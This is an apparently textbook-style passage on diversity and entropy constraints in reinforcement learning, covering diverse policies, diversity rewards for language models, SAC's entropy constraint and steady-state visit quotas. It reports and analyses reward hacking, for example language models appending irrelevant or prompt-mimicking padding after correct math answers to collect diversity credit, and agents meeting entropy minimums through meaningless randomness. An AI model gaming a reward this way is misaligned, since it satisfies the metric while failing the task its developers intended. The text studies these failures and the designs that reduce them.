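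A designer can instead swap the objective and the constraint. In *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) maximize diversity while requiring every policy to earn at least a set share of the best possible reward, usually 90%. They describe each policy by its successor features, which they define as long-run averages of measurements such as joint positions and velocities. Each new policy earns a diversity reward for making its averages differ from those of earlier policies. A simulated two-legged walker learned to stand on both legs, on either leg, and with its legs spread, and a simulated dog learned to stand on three legs.

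Zahavy and colleagues point out that if policies can differ only by performing badly, this method returns good policies that are all alike. The diversity requirement then goes visibly unmet, instead of being met by deliberately bad performance. The result still depends on the choice of features, because a policy can give up the 10% of reward it is allowed to lose for any difference the features register. Capping the difference is another way to protect performance. *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits how far each follower policy may move away from a leader, so that the follower's exploration stays useful to the leader. A follower could satisfy this limit by copying the leader, so the method also rewards followers for differing from one another.

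Ideally, a designer would know whether a second good strategy exists before requiring policies to differ by a minimum amount, δ. Fu and colleagues set δ by training two policies without the requirement, measuring the difference between them, and multiplying it by 1.2 or 1.4. The resulting minimum is slightly larger than the difference that arises by chance, but it doesn't show how many strategies the task allows. Training one policy at a time gives some indication. If the next policy can meet δ only with a large loss of reward, or if its Lagrange multiplier reaches SIPO's upper limit, the designer may have run out of good strategies and can keep the policies already trained.

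The search may also have missed a strategy that exists. *Trajectory First* (2025) tested Domino, a later method that also maximizes diversity while keeping reward near its best. Domino's policies performed well, but most took the same kind of safe route around a set of obstacles. In a task where a robot arm had to press a button, all the policies in a run often used the same part of the arm. The part varied between runs, so the task allowed several solutions, but each of these runs had found only one.

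## Language models rewarded for varied answers

The same requirement can apply to several answers from one language model to the same prompt, rather than to several policies. Near-identical answers are of little use to a writer who wants story ideas or a researcher who samples many attempts at a hard problem, so developers add a reward for variety. The model may earn this reward with text unrelated to the prompt.

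### Why training narrows a model's answers

A reward that depends only on correctness does not encourage a model to keep more than one correct answer. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A half the time and by method B a fifth of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, its average reward is 0.7. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the expected update to each option is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.15 for A, 0.06 for B and −0.21 for the errors. A's lead over B grows, even though both methods are correct, because the model already uses A more often.

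Many training setups include a penalty on KL divergence, which here measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the original model:

```
maximize    E[ reward ] − β · KL(trained model ‖ original model)
```

The exact solution multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends only on the answer's reward. All correct answers have the same reward, so they would keep their original proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that real models can't reach this solution, and predicts that with a small β they drift toward a few valid answers. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that the penalty preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy, and that diversity keeps falling without it.

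Reinforcement learning causes only part of the loss in output diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that models trained from a base model by reinforcement learning alone kept 99% of the base model's diversity when rewarded for following instructions and 88% when rewarded for code. Fully post-trained models were less diverse on average.

### Measuring variety as a volume

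Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, add a diversity term to the reward. They sample several answers to each prompt and pass them through an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. As with state distances between policies, the aim is to ignore superficial differences. The objective is:

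```
L[i,j]    = dot product of the embeddings of answers i and j
objective = sum of rewards + α · log det(L) − β · KL
```

All the vectors have length one. The determinant det(L) is the squared volume of the box they span, so it is zero if two answers are identical and largest if all are unrelated. For two answers with cosine similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c².

A simpler measure, the average distance between pairs of answers, can be high when the answers form just two distant clusters. This happened in an experiment in which each model recommended a city 100 times. A model trained without a diversity term named Tokyo 97 times and New York 3 times. With average distance as the diversity term, 85 of the 100 recommendations were New Orleans or Asheville. With the determinant as the diversity term, the model named eleven cities, but 45 of its recommendations were Budapest.

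In practice, Chen and colleagues add the identity matrix to L, which keeps the logarithm from becoming hugely negative, and credit each answer with what it adds to the total. If the first three answers are identical, a fourth copy receives a credit of log(5/4) (about 0.22), and an unrelated answer receives log 2 (about 0.69). This credit depends on how the fourth answer's text differs from the others, regardless of whether the difference is useful.

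### Correct answers followed by random text

The researchers tried this objective on GSM8K, a set of school math questions, with a reward that checked only the final answer. The model learned to answer correctly and then add random or irrelevant text. In one example, it works out that Gretchen has 110 coins, gives the answer in the required format, and then writes a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of five.

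The appended text earns credit without reducing the reward, as the idle footballer's commands did. A second way of solving the coin problem would be a more useful kind of variety, but it would probably earn less credit, because it would mention the same person, coins and numbers and so have a similar embedding. It could also introduce an error.

Chen and colleagues first tried to fix this by multiplying the diversity term by the cosine similarity between prompt and response, so that irrelevant text would lower the credit. The model then appended text superficially related to the prompt. For example, after correctly calculating that Bobby's lunches and breaks add up to five hours, it wrote a new problem about walking Bobby's dog, repeated the instruction to think step by step, and solved that problem too.

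An example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose a near-copy of the other answers has a similarity to the prompt of 0.9 and a diversity credit of 0.22, for a product of 0.20. Unrelated padding might score 0.4 and 0.69, for a product of 0.28, and a new story about Bobby might score 0.8 and 0.6, for a product of 0.48. The repair favors padding that shares the prompt's names and style but differs from one response to the next.

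The dog problem ends with its own marked answer, 14, so the checker presumably accepted the first marked answer in a response. A checker that used the last one would have rejected this example but still accepted padding without a marked answer. Chen and colleagues give examples of both kinds of padding but don't report how often each occurred.

### Scoring the whole response

To prevent this padding, they replaced the answer check with a reward model, a network trained on human preferences to score the quality of a whole response. Adding an unrelated problem after the answer lowers this score. They report that the padding did not occur with this reward.

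On GSM8K, the resulting model solved 76.3% of problems in a single attempt, about the same as the 76.8% solved by a model trained without the diversity term. With ten attempts per problem, it solved 91.2%, compared with 87.9%. The ten-attempt result is more informative because extra attempts help only if they differ in ways that affect correctness. In a small study with 18 prompts from four tasks, people rated the new model's answers as more varied on 17 prompts and equally varied on one.

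The reward model penalizes padding but does not forbid it, so a large enough diversity term can outweigh the loss of quality. This happened on Dolly, a set of general instructions, when the researchers cut the weight on the identity matrix to a tenth, which penalizes similar answers much more heavily. The share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 0.69 to 0.96, while the quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

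Training can also exploit a reward model. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes story-writing models trained on a self-verification signal, without a diversity reward. They inserted stray non-English tokens into their stories, in one case apparently in place of a newspaper's name. In mathematics, a developer who switches to a reward model also replaces an exact check with an estimate that may favor a well-written wrong solution. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that needing a reward model limits their method on reasoning tasks, where answer checks are standard.

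### Diversity credit only for correct answers

Other designs keep the answer check and use gating, so that only correct responses earn diversity credit. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, call their version DIVER. It uses one of two measures in place of embeddings. One is based on how few word sequences a response shares with the others, and the other is the share of its formulas that no other response contains. The reward is:

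```
reward = correctness + λ · min(diversity, σ) · (1 if correct, otherwise 0)
```

The upper limit σ caps the diversity credit, and the weight λ falls during training, so variety counts most at the start.

Hu and colleagues found that without the gate, rewarding diversity in all responses, or only in wrong ones, made responses extremely long and sharply reduced test accuracy. A length penalty kept the responses shorter but didn't restore accuracy. With the gate, a version combining both measures averaged 43.1% on six sets of competition-style math problems, compared with 40.7% for a standard method without a diversity reward. On the 2025 AIME, a hard high-school competition, DIVER solved 50.0% of problems within 32 attempts, 6.7 percentage points more than a method based on token entropy.

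DIVER also includes a proof that adding the diversity reward, before the cap and gate are applied, leaves the best policy unchanged. The proof treats diversity as a potential and rewards the model for changes in it from token to token. Such a guarantee normally requires every episode to end at the same potential, but in DIVER the rewards add up to the diversity of the finished response, so an unusual correct response scores higher than an ordinary one. The poor results without the gate suggest that the protection comes from the gate rather than the theorem.

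The gate fails, however, if the model can separate the correct part of a response from the padding. If a response consists of a solution followed by extra text, and the checker evaluates only the answer in the solution, a correct answer keeps the gate open whatever follows. The model can then choose the extra text purely for its diversity score.

The table gives the expected reward for several behaviors in an invented example with λ = 0.5. The familiar method is correct 90% of the time and has a diversity of 0.2, while a different method is correct 70% of the time and has a diversity of 0.5. Padding raises the diversity of the familiar method to 0.6, and random text with no answer has a diversity of 0.8.

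| Behavior | Credit for all responses | Credit only if correct | Same, capped at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar method | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Different method | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Familiar method with padding | 1.20 | 1.17 | 1.08 |
| Random text | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

The gate removes the reward for random text, which matters most on hard questions. If the familiar method were correct only 10% of the time, it would earn 0.20 without the gate, half as much as random text. The gate also lowers the expected reward for the different method, because a failed attempt now loses its diversity credit too. Padding still earns the most in every column. The cap reduces its gain from 0.18 to 0.09, but also reduces the credit for the different method.

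DIVER's formula measure can be gamed in the same way. A solution scores 0 if it has two formulas and both also appear in other responses. Adding six made-up formulas after the answer raises its score to 6/8, or 0.75. Hu and colleagues do not report such padding, and a judge model ranked DIVER's solutions first in 76.4% of cases, using criteria that included relevance and efficiency. Padding may never have arisen during training, or the falling weight and the cap may have made the reward for it too small to reinforce it.

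A gate protects the diversity reward only if the checker reads everything that the diversity measure reads. Measuring diversity only up to the marked answer would remove the credit for text appended after it. This would make padding harder, but the model could still put irrelevant steps before the answer.

### A quality threshold for each prompt

Stories and research ideas have no correct answer to check against, so a gate on the diversity reward has to use a quality score. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) gives diversity credit only to stories above a quality threshold. Stories below it still receive a graded quality reward so that the model can improve. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines quality with a learned measure of whether answers differ in meaning. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026)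 describes this method as multiplying the two, so diversity adds little to the reward when quality is low.

*Forty Shades of Blue* sets a separate threshold for each prompt. Its method, MoDA, gives one model six numbered roles, with instructions such as "You are role 3", and rewards each role for answering differently from the others:

```
reward    = quality + 100 · (1 if score ≥ threshold, otherwise 0) · distance + penalties
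threshold = lowest reference score + α · (highest − average reference score)
```

The reference scores come from a reward model's ratings of five answers by the original model. The distance is from each answer to the most similar of the other five in its group, so two identical answers earn nothing even if the rest are varied. The penalties are for excessive length, switching languages, and formatting errors or mentions of the role.

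After training, the model's answers to unseen open-ended prompts were much more varied, and their average embedding distance rose from 0.132 to 0.482. Without role instructions, the model's average accuracy on seven general benchmarks rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. The researchers also trained versions with other rewards, including a plain weighted sum of quality and diversity.

| Reward | Accuracy without roles | Accuracy with roles | Distance between answers |
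|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Sum, diversity weight 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Sum, diversity weight 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Sum, diversity weight 100 | 61.6% | 5.4% | 0.970 |
| MoDA, with the quality gate | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

The three versions with the highest measured diversity were almost useless when given a role. Without a role, their accuracy stayed close to the original model's 62.9%, so a developer who tested them only that way would miss the failure. Good answers to one prompt usually share a topic, so an average distance near 1 is a warning sign. MoDA's distance is lower in this comparison than in the main test, perhaps because the models here had half as much training.

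Once an answer passes the threshold, a 0.01 increase in distance adds a full point to its reward, while the quality term is bounded. The model can therefore increase its reward by giving up any quality above the threshold for more variety. The threshold is also fairly lenient, since it starts from the worst of the five reference answers. This may explain one of the less favorable results, on a set of creative prompts called NoveltyBench. When the model could reason before answering, distance rose from 0.258 to 0.800, but the quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

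The length penalty also leaves room for padding when a prompt needs only one line, because it starts only after 512 tokens, or several hundred words. When the researchers trained another model, GLM-4-9B, it began adding needless preambles, which they attribute to the reward model's bias toward long answers. Removing the preambles raised its NoveltyBench score from 2.74 to 3.30, still below the original model's 4.14, so the preambles account for only part of the decline.

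Some of the variety in MoDA's published examples also comes from presentation. When asked for one cocktail made with rum, one role answers as an archivist in an invented world before giving the recipe. A novelist might like this, but someone who only wanted the recipe would probably consider it padding. The same embedding distance could come from variety that suits either user, so the quality score has to reflect which kind the prompt calls for.

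### Credit for what each valid answer adds

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, use a stricter gate for mathematics. They train a model to rewrite expert solutions in a style closer to that of the model that will later learn from them. The system samples ten rewrites of each solution. A rule first checks the final answer, and if it is correct, a judge model decides whether the reasoning is valid. Only rewrites that pass both checks can earn diversity credit:

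```
D(S)   = average embedding distance between pairs in the set S of valid rewrites
credit = max(0, D(S) − D(S without this rewrite))
```

Suppose three of four valid rewrites are identical and the fourth is at a distance of 0.3 from each of them. The average distance over all six pairs is 0.15, and it falls to 0 if the fourth is removed, so the fourth earns 0.15. Removing one of the copies would raise the average to 0.20, so the copies earn nothing and don't share the credit that the fourth produced. But if the four rewrites form two pairs of copies, removing any one leaves the average unchanged, and none of them earns credit. The formula then doesn't reward keeping the two kinds in balance, although a rewrite that differed from both would still earn some credit.

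Wang and colleagues tested the design by training a 3-billion-parameter model on the rewrites. Without the diversity reward, the model's average math score fell from 21.1 to 20.2 and its score on general subjects from 43.2 to 40.9. Applying the diversity and style rewards to invalid rewrites as well lowered the math score to 19.5 and reduced the share of valid rewrites from 75.0% to 71.6%. The diversity reward and the restriction to valid rewrites therefore both helped the trained model, but these scores don't measure what kind of variety the rewrites contained.

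The judge reads more of the response than an answer checker does, so it could reject a solution with an unrelated problem attached. That depends on whether it counts correct but irrelevant reasoning as valid, since the problem about Bobby's dog could be solved correctly. If the judge accepts such a passage, the padded rewrite gets the most marginal credit because it differs most from the others. Wang and colleagues have not compared the judge's decisions with those of human reviewers, so its error rate is unknown.

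## Minimum randomness in robot control and language-model training

An agent that settles on one action too early may never discover a better one, so developers often require some randomness in its choices. This is a coverage constraint on individual actions, whereas the diversity rewards for language models compare finished answers. The usual measure of randomness is entropy, as for a research agent's choice of tools, but here without scaling the maximum to 1:

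```
H(s) = − Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)      summed over the actions a
```

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits. Entropy is 0 bits if the policy always takes the same action in a state, 0.47 bits if it chooses between two actions with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and 1 bit if the two are equally likely. Natural logarithms give entropy in nats, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats. For continuous actions such as motor torques, an integral replaces the sum, and the entropy can be negative.

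### The entropy constraint in soft actor-critic

Soft actor-critic, or SAC, is a widely used learning method for robot control. It trains a critic, which estimates the future reward that each action leads to, and an actor, which is the policy. The original version maximized reward plus entropy times a fixed weight α, called the temperature. A suitable temperature depends on the size of the rewards, so it differs between tasks and changes as the policy improves. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, therefore turned the bonus into a constraint:

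```
maximize    E[ total reward ]
subject to  E[ −log π(a|s) ] ≥ H_min
```

The second line requires an average entropy of at least H_min over the states that the agent visits. The formal problem has one such constraint for each time step, but the working algorithm uses a single temperature and averages over samples of stored experience. The temperature is now the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, and the algorithm adjusts it in small steps that reduce this quantity:

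```
J(α) = α · (average entropy − H_min)
```

The temperature therefore rises when the policy is less random than required and falls when it is more random. H_min is usually set to minus the number of action dimensions, for example −6 nats for HalfCheetah, a simulated runner with six motors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview, still gives this rule. If each motor command ranges from −1 to 1, an entropy of −1 nat per command is equivalent to spreading it evenly over about 18% of the range.

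Haarnoja and colleagues constrain the average entropy so that entropy can vary across states. They argue that an agent should explore more where the best action is uncertain and act more predictably where good and bad actions clearly differ.

### Randomness where the choice doesn't matter

That freedom also lets an agent meet the requirement without exploring any choice that matters. Suppose an agent has two actions, so its maximum entropy is 1 bit. In 90% of its visits to states, both actions have the same result. The other 10% are to a critical state, where the worse action loses 1 unit of reward. If the agent chooses evenly when the actions have the same result and always takes the same action in the critical state, its average entropy is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 bits. It meets a 0.9-bit requirement with no exploration in the critical state.

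The table gives the best policy under this requirement and two stricter ones.

| Requirement | Entropy in the irrelevant state | Share of worse actions in the critical state | Reward lost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 0.9 bits | 1 bit | 0% | 0 |
| Average of 0.95 bits | 1 bit | 11% | 0.011 |
| 0.9 bits in every state | at least 0.9 bits | 32% | 0.032 |

Raising the required average eventually forces some exploration in the critical state, because the irrelevant state can contribute at most 1 bit. Requiring 0.9 bits in every state closes the loophole, but the agent must then take the worse action almost a third of the time, even after it has learned which one is worse.

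SAC's automatic temperature does not solve this problem. Any positive temperature makes the policy choose evenly between actions of equal value, so the irrelevant state alone keeps the average entropy at 0.9 bits or more. If the target is below 0.9 bits, the algorithm keeps lowering the temperature, and exploration in the critical state gradually disappears.

This defeats the purpose if the agent's early estimates rank the two actions in the critical state wrongly. The agent will then keep taking the worse action and gather no evidence to correct the mistake, even though its average entropy meets the target. If it has already tried both actions often enough to tell which is better, random behavior there would only lose reward, and the policy is what Haarnoja and colleagues intended.

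The purpose may also be robustness. Haarnoja and colleagues trained a four-legged robot, Minitaur, on flat ground for about two hours. It could then walk on a slope, push through wooden blocks and step down stairs, and they attribute this to entropy maximization in training. Random leg movements plausibly help because the robot has to recover from them, whereas it would not have to recover from random commands that don't affect its balance.

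A similar loophole exists within a single action, because the entropies of independent motor commands add. If one of HalfCheetah's six motors hardly affected its running, the policy could spread that command evenly over the full range, which would contribute 0.69 nats. The other five would then need only −1.34 nats each, equivalent to an even spread over 13% of the range instead of 18%. This is a milder version of the idle footballer case, in which the player's random commands made two policies count as different.

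### When entropy makes a bad action look good

SAC counts future entropy as part of an action's value, so it can favor actions that let the agent behave randomly afterward. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows that this can make the agent choose the wrong action even after training has converged.

In their toy problem, every action is a number between −1 and 1. A negative number at the start leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad state. In the good state, an action between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1, and any other action loses 20. In the bad state, every action loses 1. The best plan is clearly to go to the good state and act precisely. With a temperature of 1, however, the two states have these values before discounting:

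```
good state:    1 + ln 0.2 = −0.61
bad state:    −1 + ln 2   = −0.31
```

The logarithms are the entropies of an even spread over the acceptable actions, which cover a width of 0.2 in the good state and 2 in the bad one. The bad state's extra 2.3 nats of entropy outweigh its 2-unit lower reward, and SAC learned to go there. Zhang and colleagues also ran proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method, without an entropy bonus, and it learned to go to the good state. In this example the preference reverses at a temperature of about 0.87, but they prove that for any positive temperature, some reward below the good state's 1 is enough to make the agent prefer the bad state. They also prove that adding suitable intermediate states to any problem with continuous actions can make the entropy-maximizing policy arbitrarily bad without changing the policy that earns the most reward.

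In a comparison on six control tasks, SAC with a fixed temperature of 0.2 did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a realistically simulated quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. In one critical state, the vehicle had to brake and turn back toward the path. Estimated reward alone was highest for the small range of actions that would do this, but when the estimate included entropy, it was higher for driving on, farther from the path.

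On the other three tasks, SAC did better. A simulated hopping robot, for example, tried leaning forward, which seemed worse at that stage of training but made higher rewards possible later. Zhang and colleagues also modified SAC to ignore entropy wherever the two estimates differed greatly, and this mostly corrected SAC's errors with the vehicle and the quadrotor. They do not propose the modified version as a practical algorithm, because comparing the estimates across all actions is unrealistic with many action dimensions.

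This problem differs from degenerate fulfillment. The agent in the two-action example meets a requirement with useless randomness and still earns the highest possible reward, whereas the agent in the toy problem has no minimum to meet and loses reward because the entropy bonus changes which actions look good. A constraint could avoid this error, because a policy could meet the usual target of −1 by spreading its first action evenly over the negative half (0 nats) and its second over the narrow band (−1.61 nats), for an average of −0.80. But when Zhang and colleagues ran SAC with automatic temperature on the control tasks, it improved results on only some of the three where SAC had failed, and still did not surpass PPO.

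### A minimum that acts as a target

Kobayashi (2023) objects in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint* that the usual temperature update doesn't treat H_min as a minimum. Whenever entropy exceeds H_min, the update lowers the temperature, which pulls entropy back down. In practice, entropy mostly converges to H_min, as it would under an equality constraint, and practitioners call H_min the "target entropy". *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2021) describes the update the same way.

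Kobayashi's remedy adds a slack variable, a learned amount Δ(s) ≥ 0 by which entropy may exceed the minimum in each state:

```
H(s) = H_min + Δ(s)
```

The temperature update then targets H_min + Δ(s). A separate rule moves Δ(s) toward the policy's actual surplus when the two differ by more than a small tolerance, and otherwise shrinks it gradually. In simulated walking and running tasks, this version mostly had higher entropy and better withstood deliberate disturbances.

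Kobayashi's criticism seems too strong as an objection to how SAC solves its constrained problem. When reward alone favors a predictable policy, randomness beyond the minimum loses reward, so the correct solution is to stay at the minimum. Haarnoja and colleagues expected this and therefore left out an upper limit. The criticism is stronger as an objection to the goal, because a minimum does not require a robot to be as random as the task safely allows, even if the designer wants that. Kobayashi also writes the constraint separately for each state, whereas the original averages over states.

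Choosing H_min well matters more if the agent will end up at that level. *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (2024) notes that the temperature grows without limit if no policy can reach the target. When the number of available actions varies between states, an agent may also loop among states with few actions and never reach the target. *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) proposes constraining the entropy of a whole trajectory instead of single steps, which would give the agent even more freedom over where to be random.

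### Entropy collapse in language models

A language model chooses each token, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of 100,000 or more. When developers train it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, its average entropy per token often drops quickly to a low level and accuracy stops improving. Researchers call this entropy collapse. In *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, Shen (2025) gives one reason for the link by proving, for a simplified model, that the policy gradient, which drives learning, can be no larger than twice the entropy. Low entropy therefore leaves only a small gradient to learn from.

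The obvious remedy, an entropy bonus with a fixed weight as in early SAC, helped very little in Shen's experiments. It raised average accuracy on six math benchmarks from 45.0% to 45.2% for one small model and from 61.6% to 62.5% for another. Shen attributes this to vocabulary size. Entropy is highest when all tokens are equally likely, so the bonus spreads probability across the whole vocabulary, where nearly every token is wrong. Shen's bound on the resulting loss grows with vocabulary size and response length, and shrinks when more responses are correct. In a synthetic problem with 100,000 actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 were optimal, but not when five or fewer were.

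The cost-per-credit rule leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a model is certain of its next token and gives up 1% of that probability. Entropy rises by 0.08 bits if the 1% goes to one sensible alternative, and by 0.25 bits if it is spread evenly over 100,000 tokens. Random tokens therefore bring about three times as much credit for the same loss of probability on the preferred token. They may do more harm to the answer, but training penalizes the model for that only if the answer turns out to be wrong, whereas the entropy bonus applies to every token.

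### Entropy from meaningless tokens

Two studies show directly that a model can raise its entropy in useless ways. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter math model using an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.005. Within 40 training steps, the model was almost equally likely to begin its answer with any token in the vocabulary, and it wrote mostly meaningless text. It was uncertain at almost every point in a solution, whereas the original model had been uncertain at only a few. This did not happen with a weight of 0.001.

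Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, found the same problem in a less extreme form. They tracked words such as "wait" and "however", which can begin a new line of reasoning, and words such as "cost" and "fine", which were out of place in the math problems. Ordinary training made the model stop using the first group as low-probability continuations. An entropy bonus did not prevent this and made the model produce more of the second group. Accuracy then collapsed sooner than without the bonus.

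Both studies used entropy bonuses with fixed weights, so they show models producing useless entropy, but not to meet a required minimum. A bonus keeps rewarding more entropy at any level, just as the bonus per check led to sham checks on every step. A constraint would stop rewarding entropy at the required level, but a model could still reach that level by varying irrelevant words.

### The minority of tokens that matter

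*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that adding randomness to most tokens in a response is unhelpful. The paper analyzes over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only 20% had more than 0.672. The high-entropy tokens were often words like "suppose", "since" and "however", which set the direction of the reasoning, while the lowest-entropy tokens finished a word or completed a formula.

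A 32-billion-parameter model averaged 70.7% accuracy on six math benchmarks when it was trained on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, compared with 66.6% when it was trained on all tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model scored about the same either way. Training on only the other 80% gave much worse results. In a separate test, making the model choose more randomly at low-entropy tokens could produce nonsense, while doing so at high-entropy tokens did far less damage.

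These results make degenerate fulfillment plausible but don't demonstrate it, because Wang and colleagues trained without an entropy bonus or requirement. Average entropy doesn't distinguish between the two groups of tokens. Adding 0.1 nats to each token in the 80% group raises the average by 0.08 nats, as does adding 0.4 nats to each token in the 20% group. But the first change disrupts spelling and arithmetic, while the second opens up new approaches. The overview *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) concludes that developers have to decide where to encourage entropy as well as how much.

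### Limiting which entropy counts

Several methods change the entropy measure so that random tokens earn less credit. Jiang and colleagues measure entropy over only the most likely tokens at each position, taking just enough to reach a set total probability, and only at the highest-entropy positions in each response. They also replace the bonus with a penalty for moving away from the model's initial entropy in either direction. Averaged over five math benchmarks, accuracy was 46.1%, compared with 44.5% for a plain bonus and 44.2% for no bonus. With majority voting over many attempts, the figures were 54.6%, 49.2% and 48.7%.

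Restricting the measure removes most of the credit for nonsense, but not the credit for choices that make no difference. For example, "so" and "thus" may both be likely at the start of a sentence, and choosing between them at random raises the entropy at a high-entropy position without changing the argument. This corresponds to the irrelevant state in the two-action example. Shen suggests that future methods could group similar actions before computing entropy, which would address this problem.

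Shen's own method, AEnt, leaves out the least likely quarter or third of the vocabulary and computes a "clamped" entropy over the rest. If those shares are of the number of tokens, tens of thousands of tokens remain, so the restriction is much looser than that of Jiang and colleagues. AEnt also keeps entropy within a band by raising the bonus's weight when entropy is too low and lowering it when entropy is too high. The two small models averaged 46.8% and 64.4% with AEnt, about 2 points more than with a plain bonus. When the weight was held constant, clamped entropy still surged partway through training, and the model's responses became longer and repeated the same reasoning, with no improvement in score. This suggests that the added entropy was useless, although Shen reports only that the changes occurred together.

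An upper limit is therefore more useful here than in Kobayashi's robot tasks, where the concern was that entropy stayed too low. *EntroPIC* (2025) uses a feedback controller to hold average token entropy at a set level. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) lets the level vary during training, with a lower bound of 20% of the initial entropy. But keeping average entropy at a suitable level may not be enough. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) reports that competing methods kept entropy at moderate levels and still scored much lower than its own method. That method makes entropy change over time as it does in training on general-purpose data.

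Other methods focus on particular tokens instead of the total. Huang and colleagues filter out tokens with less than 2% of the probability of the most likely one, then penalize the model for abandoning the remaining unlikely tokens after a failed response. This kept training stable for about 3,000 steps. In a shorter run, a 14-billion-parameter model averaged 60.2% on five math benchmarks, 2.7 points above the best earlier method they tested. The filter depends on useful tokens being more likely on average than irrelevant ones, so it may discard a useful token that is rare. *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reduces the entropy of failed responses, which it treats as noise, and preserves the entropy of successful ones. This resembles gating, and it may discourage a promising approach that failed because of a later mistake.

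Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test of an actual minimum in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They measured a 7-billion-parameter model's entropy before training and set that level as the minimum. They applied an entropy bonus only while entropy was below the minimum, and increased the bonus's weight the longer entropy stayed there. Entropy first fell sharply, then rose and fluctuated around the minimum. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept improving and surpassed that of a model trained without the requirement. At least some of the required entropy was probably useful, though the result doesn't show which tokens supplied it.

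Jin and colleagues also found that entropy doesn't reliably indicate performance. During training, its rank correlation with average accuracy was 0.42 on the 2024 AIME, 0.05 on the 2025 AIME and −0.89 on a programming benchmark. So a developer who knows only that a model meets its entropy requirement can't tell whether the randomness is helping.

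## Visit quotas for patrols and inspections

A designer can also set a coverage constraint without using entropy, by requiring an agent to spend a minimum share of its time in certain states. For example, a patrol robot might have to be at a loading dock at least 20% of the time. But this share is an average, so it doesn't determine when the visits happen or in which runs.

### Steady-state planning

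Steady-state planning is the search for a policy whose long-run shares of time stay within set limits. Its linear program resembles the earlier one for occupancy measures, without the discounting. Let x(s,a) be the long-run share of time the agent spends taking action a in state s. For a region that needs 20% of the agent's time, the basic program is:

```
maximize    Σ x(s,a) r(s,a)
subject to  Σ x(s,a) ≥ 0.2                         summed over states s in the region
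            Σₐ x(s,a) = Σ x(s′,a′) P(s | s′,a′)    for every state s
            Σ x(s,a) = 1,   x(s,a) ≥ 0
```

*Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (Atia, Beckus and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with an agent stranded on three frozen islands. The agent starts at a random place on the largest island and can cross to either of the two small ones, but it can never leave a small island. Each small island has 16 squares, including four with logs, one for building a canoe and one for fishing. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step onto a fishing square. On each small island, it must spend at least 25% of its time at the logs, 5% at the canoe square and 10% at the fishing square. The quotas for the two islands add up to 80% of its time.

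Atia and colleagues compared their own programs with two older formulations. The table gives the actual shares of time under each resulting policy, the reward each program predicted, and the reward its policy earned.

| Program | Logs, island 1 | Logs, island 2 | Canoe, island 1 | Promised reward | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atia and colleagues, least restrictive | 25% | 25% | 5% | 0.362 | 0.362 |
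| Atia and colleagues, most restrictive | 25% | 25% | 5% | 0.355 | 0.355 |
| Kallenberg's program of 1983 | 17% | 36% | 4% | 0.362 | 0.328 |
| Discounted program, γ = 0.9999 | 18% | 15% | 3% | 0.362 | 0.553 |

The discounted program fails because it gives early steps more weight, so a policy can meet the quota early and violate it in the long run. Its agent earned more by spending extra time fishing.

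Kallenberg's program fails for a different reason. Suppose an agent is equally likely to start in either of two states and can stay in either one. In the program's solution, a sixth of all runs may move from the first state to the second before settling, which gives final shares of 1/3 and 2/3. But the standard way of turning the solution into a policy uses only the settled behavior, which is to stay put. The agent then stays wherever it started, and the shares are 1/2 and 1/2.

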